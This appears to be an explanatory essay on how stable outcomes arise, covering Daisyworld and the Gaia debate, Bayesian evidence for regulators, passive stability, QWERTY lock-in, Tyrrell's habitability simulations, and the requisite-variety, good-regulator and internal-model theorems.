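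The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins raised a more specific objection than the complaint about foresight. Natural selection favours traits that help their carriers leave more offspring than their competitors. A trait that improves the whole planet's climate helps those competitors just as much, so if it also hinders its carrier in any way, organisms without it will outbreed those that have it. Selection between planets could favour regulation in principle, but, as Arthur sums up the objection, there is only one Gaia and it has no daughter planets. Lovelock (2003) wrote that he had come to agree with the two biologists about what selection acts on, but still believed that something keeps the Earth habitable.

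Lovelock's Daisyworld model accepts his critics' premise that nothing selects for regulation. On a cold planet, black daisies spread because they are warmer than the white daisies next to them, and they warm the planet as a by-product. Selection between neighbours thus changes the areas of the two colours in the direction that regulates the planet's temperature.

Biologists replied that "cheats" would ruin the regulation. A grey daisy, for example, would save the energy of making pigment and still enjoy the climate that the others provide. Lenton and Lovelock report a test in which such daisies grew 5 per cent faster than the rest. The grey daisies took over only while the sun alone kept the planet comfortable. Once it was hotter, white daisies displaced them, because being white helped growth more than making pigment slowed it. Life persisted over the same range of solar brightness as before.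 This result requires pigment to give a net benefit to the daisy that makes it, and Lenton and Lovelock conclude that regulation can emerge only from traits that benefit their carriers in this way.

They also showed that the regulator does not have to be present at the start. In one set of runs, the planet started with only grey daisies, and the albedo of their descendants could mutate in steps of 0.05. As the sun brightened, each paler mutant spread because it was cooler than its parents, and life lasted until *L* = 1.50. When mutations were rare, the outcome depended on chance. In one of ten runs all the paler types evolved, while in two others no new type became common and life ended at about *L* = 1.1.

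This is a good answer to the claim that selection among individuals can never produce planetary regulation, but a weaker answer to the claim that it usually won't. In Daisyworld, a daisy changes its own surroundings and the planet's in the same direction, which Lenton and Lovelock acknowledge is a special case. A microbe that releases a gas into the atmosphere may benefit no more from it than a microbe on the other side of the world.

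### Daisies that adapt

Evolution is another problem for the model, because organisms that adapt to every change no longer counteract it. The loop works because daisies grow less well when their temperature moves away from 22.5 °C. If descendants of the black daisies evolved to grow best at 31 °C, the brighter sun would no longer put them at a disadvantage, and their area would not shrink.

In *Darwinian Daisyworld*, Robertson and Robinson (1998) let the organisms' best growth temperature shift towards the prevailing one. Regulation failed when adaptation was fast. They suggested a trade-off between organisms' ability to regulate an environment collectively and their ability to adapt to it.

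Lenton and Lovelock replied that this version of the model lets daisies adapt to any temperature and grow equally well at all of them. Real organisms cannot, because chemistry and cell structure limit the temperatures they can adapt to, and surviving near those limits takes extra energy. When Lenton and Lovelock added limits to the model and made growth slower near them, regulation returned.

How much of it returned is a separate question. Lenton and Lovelock measured the average strength of the feedback by making the sun's brightness oscillate slightly and comparing the response with that of a dead planet. Their measure, with its sign reversed, equals the loop gain *K* in the heating formula if we ignore whether the planet warms or cools in response.

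| Daisies | Life persists from *L* = | to *L* = | Average *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey only | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Black and white | 0.68 | 1.50 | 3.94 |
| Black, white and grey cheats | 0.68 | 1.50 | 4.95 |
| Albedo mutates between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| Best growth temperature adapts within bounds | 0.51 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

About a fifth of a small disturbance reaches the planet's temperature when *K* = 3.94, and about 70 per cent does when *K* = 0.43. The adapting daisies survive a far wider range of sunlight, but largely because they tolerate more heat and cold, as Lenton and Lovelock themselves say. Their reply refutes the claim that adaptation must destroy regulation, but much of Robertson and Robinson's trade-off remains, since the daisies that last longest regulate the temperature far less strongly than the original ones. Someone who saw only that life had persisted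 could easily attribute its survival to regulation when it was largely due to tolerance.

### Can survival alone produce a regulator?

If organisms' effects on their neighbourhood do not match their effects on the planet, some other process would have to favour regulation. One candidate is *selection by survival*. Suppose life arises on many planets and affects their climates in different, unplanned ways. It survives where it happens to steady the climate and dies out where it drives the climate to an extreme. After a few billion years, most of the planets that still have life may have regulators, although no planet has reproduced.

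*Sequential selection* applies the same idea to a single planet. If a biosphere upsets its climate, it collapses, and the survivors start again with a different mix of species. This can happen many times, but the resets stop once a mix arises that keeps the climate steady. Worden (2009), in *Notes from the Greenhouse World*, offers this as a direct response to Doolittle and Dawkins. In his series of models, sequential selection produces communities that stabilize both themselves and the climate.

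Neither process requires regulation to give anything an advantage over its neighbours. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) concludes that regulation arising this way may be an observer effect rather than a basic feature of living planets. Observers could have evolved only during a long stable period, so they will find themselves in one even if such periods are rare.

Arthur argues that simple survival is a poor way to produce anything complicated. He compares it to pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes, which sorts the stones but makes no new ones. He illustrates this with Dawkins's example of finding a particular sequence of 23 letters by chance. Guessing the whole sequence at random, once per second, would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter once it is found cuts the search to about ten minutes.

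Large numbers help a blind search surprisingly little. A billion guesses are enough to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion searchers with a billion guesses each can find one of only about twelve letters. By the same formula, a trillion planets with one try each would be enough for about eight letters.

Arthur therefore looks for processes that retain part of any earlier gain in durability, which he calls *cumulative selection*. It requires that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each new state is about as durable as the one before it. A change that makes the system less durable is soon replaced, while one that makes it more durable stays. This doesn't require a population, because a single system can go through the states in turn. Sequential selection is cumulative only if something carries over from one collapse to the next,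 such as species that survive in refuges or chemical cycles that continue.

The letter puzzle supports Arthur's preference for processes with memory, but it doesn't show that blind survival could never produce a regulator. Whether it could depends on how many features have to be right at once, which nobody knows for a planet. Daisyworld regulates itself with two colours of daisy, or even one. Arthur allows that there may be many self-regulating states, which would make it easier to hit one of them.

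Survival, whether or not it is cumulative, is also limited as an explanation of regulation because it retains whatever lasts, for whatever reason. Arthur repeats an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, in which granite weathers into a beach because its quartz grains persist while its feldspar and mica dissolve. The quartz lasts simply because it is hard to dissolve. Survival makes regulators common among old things only where disturbances would have destroyed the things that lacked one. The heated room in a cold week was informative because it met the same condition.

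### From Daisyworld to the Earth

Daisyworld is a working example of regulation without aims, produced by ordinary natural selection, so it shows that this is possible. It gives almost no evidence about how common such regulation is or whether the Earth has it. Watson and Lovelock said they were not modelling the Earth and called any extrapolation to it "rather tenuous". Later modellers have been similarly cautious. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which treats temperature and the star's brightness as variables with their own dynamics, still describes the system as a toy model.

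Watson and Lovelock sketched a feedback loop that might work on the Earth. If life removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it adds, a colder climate would slow that removal by extending the barren polar regions and reducing the total activity of living things. The gas would then build up and warm the planet again.

Parts of this are plausible. Organisms speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Lenton and Lovelock suggest that the traits responsible most likely evolved because weathering releases phosphorus and other nutrients. Unlike a black daisy, which benefits from being warmer, these organisms benefit in a way unrelated to temperature. Lenton and Lovelock cite an estimate that this faster weathering has cooled the Earth by 15 to 45 °C. To regulate temperature, however, the cooling would have to strengthen as the planet warmed and weaken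 as it cooled. If life cooled the planet by the same 30 °C in every climate, it would lower the temperature without correcting any departure from it.

In the model, removing the daisies shows what they contribute. For the Earth, researchers have to estimate what the planet would have been like without life, which is the subject of *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026). Without such an estimate, a long habitable history could reflect regulation by life, regulation by geology alone, or luck. Other planets may eventually offer a test, since *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) predicts that self-regulating life would widen the zone around a star in which planets can stay habitable.

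Researchers can also test individual feedback loops on Earth, and the results have often contradicted the Gaia hypothesis. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, credits it with prompting many conjectures about how organisms might regulate the atmosphere and climate, but finds that the available data refute them in many important cases.

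## What besides a regulator can make an outcome last?

The Earth has stayed habitable for more than three billion years. An observer can judge whether this record is evidence of a regulator by comparing how probable it would be with and without one, as with the heated room in a cold week. The same comparison works for any quantity that random events disturb.

### How much a steady century is worth

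Suppose a quantity starts at zero and receives one random shock a year, as likely to push it up as down. The shocks follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly the size of a typical shock. If nothing opposes the shocks, they accumulate, but some cancel, so the standard deviation of the quantity grows only with the square root of the number of years. After 100 years it is 10.

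Now suppose that something removes half of each deviation before the next shock arrives. Halving a deviation divides its variance by four, and each shock adds a variance of 1, so the spread *s* stops growing when

*s*² = *s*²/4 + 1

This gives *s* ≈ 1.15, however many more years pass.

An observer checks after 100 years and finds the quantity within 2 of its starting value. A drifting quantity has a 16 per cent chance of being that close, and a corrected one has a 92 per cent chance. The *likelihood ratio* is 92 divided by 16, or about 5.8. If the observer initially gave correction a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds are now 5.8 to 9, or 39 per cent.

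| Typical shock | Years | Drifting quantity ends within 2 | Corrected quantity ends within 2 | Likelihood ratio | A 10% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 68% | 92% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 1 | 100 | 16% | 92% | 5.8 | 39% |
| 1 | 400 | 8% | 92% | 11.5 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95% | nearly 100% | 1.05 | 10% |

Watching longer helps, but the observer has to watch four times as long to double the ratio from 5.8. The size of the shocks matters more. A hundred years of shocks a tenth as large move a drifting quantity no further than one year of full-sized shocks, so finding it near its start is almost no evidence of regulation.

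A precise yearly record is more informative than a single reading at the end, because it shows whether the quantity tends to fall after a high reading and rise after a low one. If something is correcting the quantity, each year of the record multiplies the odds in favor of correction by about 1.2 on average, and twenty years multiply them by more than 20. This holds even when the shocks are small, provided the instruments are precise enough to measure the movements.

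The figure of 39 per cent also assumes that drift is the only alternative to correction. Suppose the observer divides the other 90 per cent equally between drift and the possibility that the quantity hardly moves, for whatever reason. A quantity that hardly moves is almost certain to end near where it started. After the century, the probability of this explanation rises from 45 to 73 per cent, and that of correction only from 10 to 15. An outcome can therefore count strongly against drift while giving a regulator only weak support.

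### A marble in a bowl passes the same test

Something that removes half of each deviation need not be a regulator. A marble in a gently shaken bowl also stays within a narrow band for as long as the shaking lasts. A weight on a spring behaves similarly. A steady push moves it by the push divided by the spring's stiffness, and the formula for how far the sun shifted the shared office's temperature has the same form. Therefore, a record of the variable alone may not distinguish passive stability from regulation.

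The philosopher Ernest Nagel faced this problem when he tried to define goal-directed behaviour. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that Nagel started from two signs. Behaviour is *plastic* if a system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. The water content of mammals' blood shows both signs. It stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest show both signs too, and Nagel conceded that, without a further condition, almost every process would count as goal-directed.

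He also required the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this condition because the laws of mechanics fix the correcting force once the displacement is known. If the bob has mass *m* and hangs at an angle *θ* from the vertical, the force pulling it back is *mg* sin *θ*, where *g* is the strength of gravity.

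Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine and its Watt governor. No law of nature ties the spread of the governor's arms to the engine's speed, so until someone connects the governor to the engine, the arms can be at any spread while the engine runs at any speed. Because the correction depends on their being connected, an investigator can point to the part that connects them.

Nagel originally required the variables to be independent, but in a working engine the governor's correction matches the disturbance. After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized this position, Nagel replied that the variables need only be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau argues that this amended condition no longer excludes the marble. If someone smashes the bowl, the force that returned the marble no longer matches its displacement, so the marble's stability, like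 the engine's, depended on how the parts were arranged.

Bedau also shows that making a pendulum more complex, so that more independent variables govern it, does not make it more goal-directed. He hangs the pendulum from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, then from a balloon, and then puts a magnet below it. In his most elaborate version, the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature around the rubber band.

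These are good objections to a definition of goal-directedness, but finding a regulating part is easier. We only need to add to Nagel's condition that the part's own state must change when the variable leaves its range. The governor's arms spread as the engine speeds up, whereas the bowl keeps the same shape wherever the marble is. Bedau's elaborate pendulum has no regulator on this test either, because none of its extra parts changes in response to the bob's position. If an engineer wired the magnet so that its current rose as the bob swung out, the pendulum would have a regulator, though this would not settle whether it had a goal.

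The line between the two kinds of stability depends partly on how much people know. What counts as independent in Nagel's sense depends on the known laws of nature, and *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had noted that people before Newton treated even rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction always had an objective basis. This hardly matters for an engine with a governor, because anyone can take the governor off, but it matters more for a cell or a planet, where investigators may not yet know which parts they could disconnect.

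### Inertia and the turnover argument

A quantity can also stay stable because the shocks to it are too small to change it much. The lens of the eye is one of the few human tissues the body is not thought to renew. Cells at its centre survive into old age because nothing has removed them, so their survival is not evidence that anything replaces or regulates them.

Inertia is fairly easy to check for. Dividing the size of a stock by the flow through it gives its turnover time, which is how long the flow would take to replace it once. If this is much longer than the record, inertia may be enough to explain the outcome. *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell, 2020) gives a turnover time of about 100,000 years for the carbon in the Earth's air, oceans, soils and living things. It cites a calculation from the 1990s in which a lasting gap of 25 per cent between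 the carbon entering and leaving this stock freezes the oceans within a few million years, or boils them away within a few tens of millions. The carbon has turned over some 30,000 times in three billion years, so inertia cannot explain why the climate remained habitable for so long.

John Wentworth, a researcher who has written about ageing, used similar reasoning to argue that slow changes need slow causes. The human body replaces most kinds of cell regularly, within days for many immune cells and the lining of the gut, and within about ten years for fat, heart and skeleton cells. Suppose it makes *P* cells of some kind each day and removes a fraction *r* of those present. Their number *N* then changes at the rate

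*dN*/*dt* = *P* − *rN*

and settles at *P*/*r*. If a cell lasts three weeks on average and production suddenly halves, nine tenths of the resulting fall is over within seven weeks.

A forty-year decline in these cells therefore cannot come simply from individual cells wearing out. Production must have been falling or removal rising over that time, and something must have caused that change. Wentworth traces the causes back until he reaches something that accumulates or runs down over decades. He applies the same reasoning to DNA damage, which increases with age even though cells repair each instance quickly. The amount of damage can rise only if damage occurs more often or repair slows, so existing damage cannot be where the process starts.

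The argument works equally well for a constant level. If the components last for weeks and the level has lasted for decades, current rates of production and removal must be holding it there. This rules out inertia, but it doesn't show that a regulator is involved. In the equation, removal increases with *N* because there are more cells to remove, so the number returns to *P*/*r* after a disturbance even if production never responds. Such a level is a settling point, like the congestion on a widened road. Physiologists disagree about whether body weight is also a settling point.

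Wentworth adds that his argument also covers feedback loops, because a loop settles in roughly the time that its slowest component needs. This is a good general rule, but it fails for a population that almost reproduces itself. Suppose 10 per cent of a population of cells die each week, cell division adds back 9.9 per cent, and a constant supply from elsewhere makes up the rest. A disturbance then fades by only 0.1 per cent a week and takes about 13 years to halve, although the average cell lasts ten weeks. Death and division rates probably seldom match this closely, but where they do, a brief disturbance years ago can explain a level that is still changing slowly today.

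Another objection is that a change in a pattern can last for decades even when every component turns over quickly. When an adult loses a fingertip, for example, new cells grow over the wound, but the fingertip usually does not return.

The reply is that such a body has more than one stable arrangement. After a small cut, the finger returns to its old form. A large injury moves it into a different form, which new cells then maintain. This saves the argument only if the list of components includes arrangements as well as materials. If a person loses thousands of small structures over a lifetime and the body never rebuilds them, the number remaining is the slow variable, even though the cells in each were new. Mutations can accumulate in a similar way, because a repair that doesn't restore the DNA exactly leaves a mutation.

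### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

A social arrangement can also last because its current use leads new people to adopt it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlived the mechanical typewriters that first used it. In 1985 the economist Paul David attributed its survival to a self-reinforcing loop. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Training was cheaper on a common layout, and skilled typists found it hard to switch. On his account, historical accidents put QWERTY slightly ahead, and the loop enlarged its lead until even a better layout could not displace it.

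A small model shows how this works. Let *x* be the share of typists who use QWERTY, and suppose that sharing a layout with everyone else is worth *n* to a newcomer. The rival layout is better by *b*. A newcomer chooses QWERTY if *nx* is greater than *n*(1 − *x*) + *b*, which means that

*x* > 1/2 + *b*/(2*n*)

With *n* = 50 and *b* = 5, newcomers choose QWERTY only if more than 55 per cent of typists already use it. If the two layouts start with equal shares, newcomers choose the better one and it takes over. If QWERTY already has 98 per cent of typists, it is worth 49 to a newcomer and the rival is worth 6, so newcomers choose QWERTY and the worse layout lasts.

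When QWERTY's share is near 98 per cent, this market looks regulated, because if a few people switch, newcomers keep choosing QWERTY and its share recovers. But no part of the market responds in order to preserve QWERTY, and the same loop would have preserved the rival had it been ahead. If QWERTY's share fell below 55 per cent, the loop would drive it out. Failure to recover from a large shock is not decisive by itself, since Daisyworld also collapsed after a large enough cull. A better sign of lock-in is that the outcome depends on which alternative got ahead first.

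Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, dispute the claim that the market kept an inferior keyboard, QWERTY. Its main rival is the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. After reviewing typing experiments and ergonomic research, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They cite three ergonomic studies that put average typing speed 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent higher on Dvorak, but do not regard this as a clear advantage.

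Defenders of David's account reply that nobody has offered a credible alternative explanation for QWERTY's dominance. They can also point to its inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes. VHM's *QWERTY forever* describes how he went on designing layouts he considered more efficient and applied for a patent on one of them, XPMCH, in 1889, a year before he died. So the reason QWERTY lasted was not that its designer still thought it best. His judgement is weaker evidence that the later layouts were better, because inventors often favour their latest work.

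Part of the disagreement is about what lock-in means. In the model, the loop holds QWERTY in place even when *b* is zero, so the typing studies do not refute the loop, but they do weaken the evidence for it. A 5 per cent gain in speed saves someone who types for an hour a day about three minutes, and learning a new layout takes time. If the gain is that small, few people had much reason to switch, and QWERTY could have lasted without strong protection. Its long survival would then be like surviving a century of very small shocks. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if a layout with a large, proven advantage had also failed to replace QWERTY.

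### Causes that stay the same or cancel out

London has about sixteen and a half hours of daylight every midsummer day. The length of the day depends on London's latitude and the tilt of the Earth's axis, and neither changes noticeably in a lifetime. Nothing measures the day's length and corrects it. When an outcome has a known cause, the simplest explanation for why it lasts is that the cause has lasted too.

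This explanation fails if the cause has changed a lot while the outcome has not. The Sun is the main source of heat for the Earth's surface, and Tyrrell notes that it has brightened by about 30 per cent over the Earth's habitable history. If nothing else had changed, either the early Earth would have been frozen or its oceans would be boiling now. Since neither happened, something must have offset most of the extra sunlight, and Earth scientists have not agreed on what it was.

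Slow trends could offset the warming from a brightening star even though they have no causal connection to it. Tyrrell lists several that would cool a planet as it ages. Continents may grow, and land reflects more sunlight than water does. The planet's internal heat declines as its radioactive elements decay. Hydrogen escapes into space, which allows oxygen to build up and remove methane, a greenhouse gas. These trends would have to match the brightening closely enough to keep the planet habitable for billions of years, which is unlikely on any one planet but may happen on a few if there are enough of them.

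### Luck that only survivors can see

Anyone who asks why their planet stayed habitable must live on one that did. Tyrrell, an Earth scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted to know how much of the Earth's long habitability might be due to luck once this is taken into account. He simulated a large population of planets, including those that failed to stay habitable and so would have no inhabitants to report it.

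Each simulated planet has only one variable, its surface temperature *T*, which changes according to

*dT*/*dt* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

Here *f*(*T*) is the net warming or cooling from all the planet's feedbacks at temperature *T*, and *φt* is a slowly growing push in one direction, such as from a brightening star. To create a planet, Tyrrell spaced between 2 and 20 points evenly from −10 to 60 °C, gave each a random rate of warming or cooling, and joined them with straight lines. A temperature is stable if the planet cools when slightly warmer and warms when slightly cooler. Because warming and cooling were equally likely at every point, the method favoured neither stability nor instability.

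He then subjected the planets to random shocks representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. A run of three billion years, roughly the time intelligent life took to evolve on Earth, included on average 12,000 shocks of about 2 °C, 220 of about 8 °C and two or three of about 32 °C. A planet failed as soon as its temperature left the habitable range.

Tyrrell first tested some extreme designs, with milder shocks and no long-term push. A planet with no feedback failed in all 1,000 runs, while a planet that always moved strongly towards the middle of the range survived all 1,000. The failures are expected, because temperature drifts when there is no feedback. With the average number of shocks in the main simulation, the temperature of such a planet would have a spread of about 280 °C after three billion years, four times the width of the habitable range.

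The main simulation ran 100,000 random planets 100 times each, changing the starting temperature and the shocks between runs but keeping each planet's feedbacks the same. About 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs succeeded. While 8,710 planets succeeded at least once, only one succeeded every time. About 8,000 of the successful planets succeeded in fewer than 50 runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than 10 (University of Southampton, 2020).

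Tyrrell found that both feedbacks and luck affected which planets survived. Feedbacks alone would have made each planet survive either all its runs or none, while luck alone would have spread the successes evenly among the planets. Instead, a planet that had survived one run had on average a 39 per cent chance of surviving another, compared with 1.45 per cent for a planet chosen at random. This 27-fold difference made survival strong evidence of helpful feedbacks, but the average survivor was still more likely to fail than to succeed if it had to start again.

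Tyrrell gave his planets both varied feedbacks and varied shocks, so a result between the extremes was fairly predictable. He altered the assumptions in 37 ways and the result always lay between the extremes, but the overall success rate differed greatly. The 39 per cent depends on his default settings, so it is not an estimate for the Earth. He also acknowledges that real climates may not be neutral between stability and instability. Like a Daisyworld without daisies, every planet radiates more heat as it warms, which counters the warming, while melting ice and increasing water vapour can amplify it.

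The simulation is more useful for showing what a single survivor can infer. Suppose that one planet in a million has a thermostat that never fails, and that each of the others has a one in 1,000 chance of staying habitable by luck. Survival is then 1,000 times as likely with a thermostat as without one. But among a million planets there will be one survivor with a thermostat and about 1,000 lucky ones, so nearly all observers will live on lucky planets. To judge whether their own planet has a thermostat, they would need to know how rare thermostats are, which they cannot learn from their planet's history. Astronomers also estimate that billions of small rocky planets orbit in our galaxy's habitable zones, so even a very unlikely success may occur on one of them.

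In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell recalls that people at a meeting of mainly Earth scientists dismissed his suggestion that chance had helped keep Earth habitable. Noah Planavsky of Yale University told Eos that researchers in the field had not really tried to think about how chance affects long-term habitability.

Evidence about the mechanism avoids some of this difficulty. The best-known candidate for a geological thermostat is the weathering of silicate rocks, which would remove carbon dioxide faster in a warm climate and slower in a cold one. Tyrrell reports mixed evidence for it. A thermostat would require weathering to have slowed as the climate gradually cooled over the past 66 million years, but it does not seem to have done so. Some researchers also attribute the recovery from a sudden warming about 56 million years ago to the burial of organic carbon instead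 of weathering. These findings do not rule out a thermostat, but they make it harder to treat the Earth's survival as proof that silicate weathering worked as one throughout.

Other planets would be better evidence, because astronomers can observe them whether or not they stayed habitable. Mars appears to have had liquid water on its surface and lost it. Tyrrell expects most planets that at first look like Earth's twins to turn out to be uninhabitable. If most of them had kept their water for billions of years as their stars brightened, luck would be a poor explanation, and a widespread stabilizing process would become much more likely.

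## What do the theorems about regulators prove?

Several theorems connect a regulator's success with what it must be able to do or must contain. They limit what a known regulator can be like, but they don't justify inferring from a steady outcome that a regulator containing a model of its surroundings produced it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the strongest claim, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. Researchers still have to collect evidence about mechanisms case by case, which is slow work for a planet.

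### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose the weather would cool a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 9 °C, and the heater has three settings, which add 2, 5 and 8 °C. The table shows how far the room ends up from its target temperature.

| Cooling by the weather | Low (adds 2) | Medium (adds 5) | High (adds 8) |
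|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **+1** | +4 | +7 |
| 2 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 3 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 4 | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| 5 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 6 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 7 | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| 8 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 9 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |

With the settings in bold, the only outcomes are +1, 0 and −1. No other choice of settings gives fewer than three outcomes. The nine entries in each column are all different, so an outcome appears at most once per column and therefore in at most three rows. Two outcomes could cover at most six rows, and the heater has to handle all nine.

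In general, if there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and no column repeats an outcome, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain. To hold the room at one temperature in all nine kinds of weather, the heater would need at least nine settings.

Alicea and colleagues restate the law more loosely, as requiring the regulator and the system to have similar variety. They add that a regulator works badly if it has far more states than the system. Neither point follows from the counting argument, which sets only a minimum variety for the regulator, depending on how many outcomes are acceptable. Adding a tenth setting to the heater, for example, would do no harm.

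The law also doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the three settings added 2, 3 and 4 °C, the heater could still restrict the room to three outcomes, but they would be +1, −2 and −5 °C. It would have to use its highest setting when the weather cools the room by 3 °C and its lowest when the weather cools it by 7 °C. By the number of outcomes, this heater is as good as the other one, although nobody would want it.

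The condition that no column repeats an outcome matters most for inferences from persistence. If an outcome could appear three times in a column, three settings might be enough to produce the same outcome for all nine disturbances. A marble in a bowl is an extreme case, because someone can push it in nine different directions and it always comes to rest at the bottom. Its table has one column, for no response, with the same outcome in every row.

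An observer who sees nine disturbances and one outcome must therefore rule out passive stability before concluding that something made nine different responses. The observer cannot use the law to do this, because the law applies only when different disturbances would produce different outcomes if the response stayed the same.

### "Every good regulator must be a model"

Conant and Ashby's theorem has had far more influence than its proof justifies. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online introduction, counts more than 1,700 citations of Conant and Ashby's paper and reports that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

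In the theorem, a system is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The regulator takes an action, and the state and the action together determine the outcome *Z*. For the heater, the state is the weather, the action is the setting, and the outcome is the departure from the target.

Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

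*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. If all nine kinds of weather are equally likely, the settings in bold give an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Leaving the heater on medium gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

They use *model* to mean a rule that assigns one regulator action to each system state. The heater's rule is to use low when the weather cools the room by 1 to 3 °C, medium for 4 to 6 and high for 7 to 9.

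The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the best possible regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. Say these are the only two outcomes, with overall probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The regulator could then slightly increase how often it chooses the action that leads to the more likely outcome. If this changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not the best possible.

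So all the actions the best regulator uses in any one state lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without any loss, and the resulting assignment of one action to each state is the mapping.

But the best regulator does not have to drop the extra actions. Suppose a room has two identical heaters, and the thermostat tosses a coin to decide which one to use. The room is as steady as it would be with a fixed choice, but the weather does not determine which heater runs. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators. They credit the observation to blog posts by the mathematician John Baez (2016) and by John Wentworth (2021), whose argument about slow causes of ageing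 came up earlier. Baez had also complained that Conant and Ashby's paper does not clearly state its hypotheses or its conclusion, and he worked out his own version of what it might have meant.

This objection is correct but fairly minor, since the coin-tossing thermostat still responds to the weather in every way that matters. The definition of "model" is a bigger problem. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) notes that the proof lets the regulator choose its action with full knowledge of the system's state. The output of a regulator that simply passes on the state it receives is a mapping of that state, even though the regulator has inferred nothing about the system.

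A rule that assigns the same action to every state is also a mapping. One reader of Wentworth's post imagined streets that tend to fill with garbage and a regulator that can clean them only some of the time. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are always dirty, so the outcome has zero entropy and the regulator is optimal and counts as a model of the streets. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had openly chosen uniformity as their measure of success. Wentworth added that one can construct an outcome variable whose entropy is low exactly when a chosen goal is well served, but conceded that the original proof does not work for this construction.

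The mapping need not be unique either. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* gives an example with ten situations and two equally good actions in each, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different rules are optimal. Each rule is a "model" of the system in Conant and Ashby's sense, so the details of any one rule may reveal little about the system.

Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment. Their example of a cow shows that such a model can be very simple. They noted that when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the animal's blood warms up without cooling first, because its skin senses the cold and its nervous system responds immediately. This response is a mapping from cold air to heat production, and a reflex can carry it out. The paper concentrates on regulators of this kind, which respond to the cause of a disturbance. It treats feedback from the error itself, as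 in a thermostat, as inferior because some error has to occur before the regulator can act.

Wentworth proposed two repairs. In the more modest one, the regulator sees some data instead of the state itself, and its success depends on the value of the outcomes instead of their entropy. According to the summary in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a best regulator that doesn't randomize needlessly takes the same action for any two readings that give it the same probabilities for the system's states. Such a regulator behaves as if it worked out those probabilities first, but the proof does not show that it does.

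His stronger version does prove something about what the regulator stores. Imagine a caretaker who reads the forecast in the morning and leaves a note for the evening shift, who learn only later which rooms need heating. The note has to be as short as possible. Suppose any two different sets of probabilities for tonight's weather would require different heater settings in at least one room. The note must then convey exactly the caretaker's probabilities. With less information, the evening shift would sometimes choose the wrong setting, and with more, the note would be longer than necessary.

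This version uses "model" in its ordinary sense, but the result depends on conditions that Conant and Ashby did not state. The regulator must store information before it knows its task, store as little as possible, and face a sufficiently wide range of tasks. A thermostat with one room and one target, for example, meets none of these conditions.

### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a result about a more specific kind of model in regulators that completely remove the effect of a disturbance.

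Proportional control cannot do this. A constant disturbance *d* leaves an error of *d*/(1 + *K*), as in the heated room, because the correction is proportional to the error and would be zero if the error were zero.

The integral term that removes this offset works as an *integrator*: it stores the correction and adjusts it as long as there is an error. Let *u*ₜ be the correction in hour *t* and *e*ₜ the remaining error. Suppose that the controller adds a fraction *k* of the error to the stored correction every hour:

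*e*ₜ = *d* − *u*ₜ

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + *ke*ₜ

The next error is then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *d* − *u*ₜ − *ke*ₜ = (1 − *k*)*e*ₜ

If *k* is one half, an error of 10 °C falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 °C in the first three hours, and it is below 0.1 °C after seven. The stored correction rises to 10 °C and stays there although almost no error remains. (If *k* is greater than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last error and the loop becomes unstable.)

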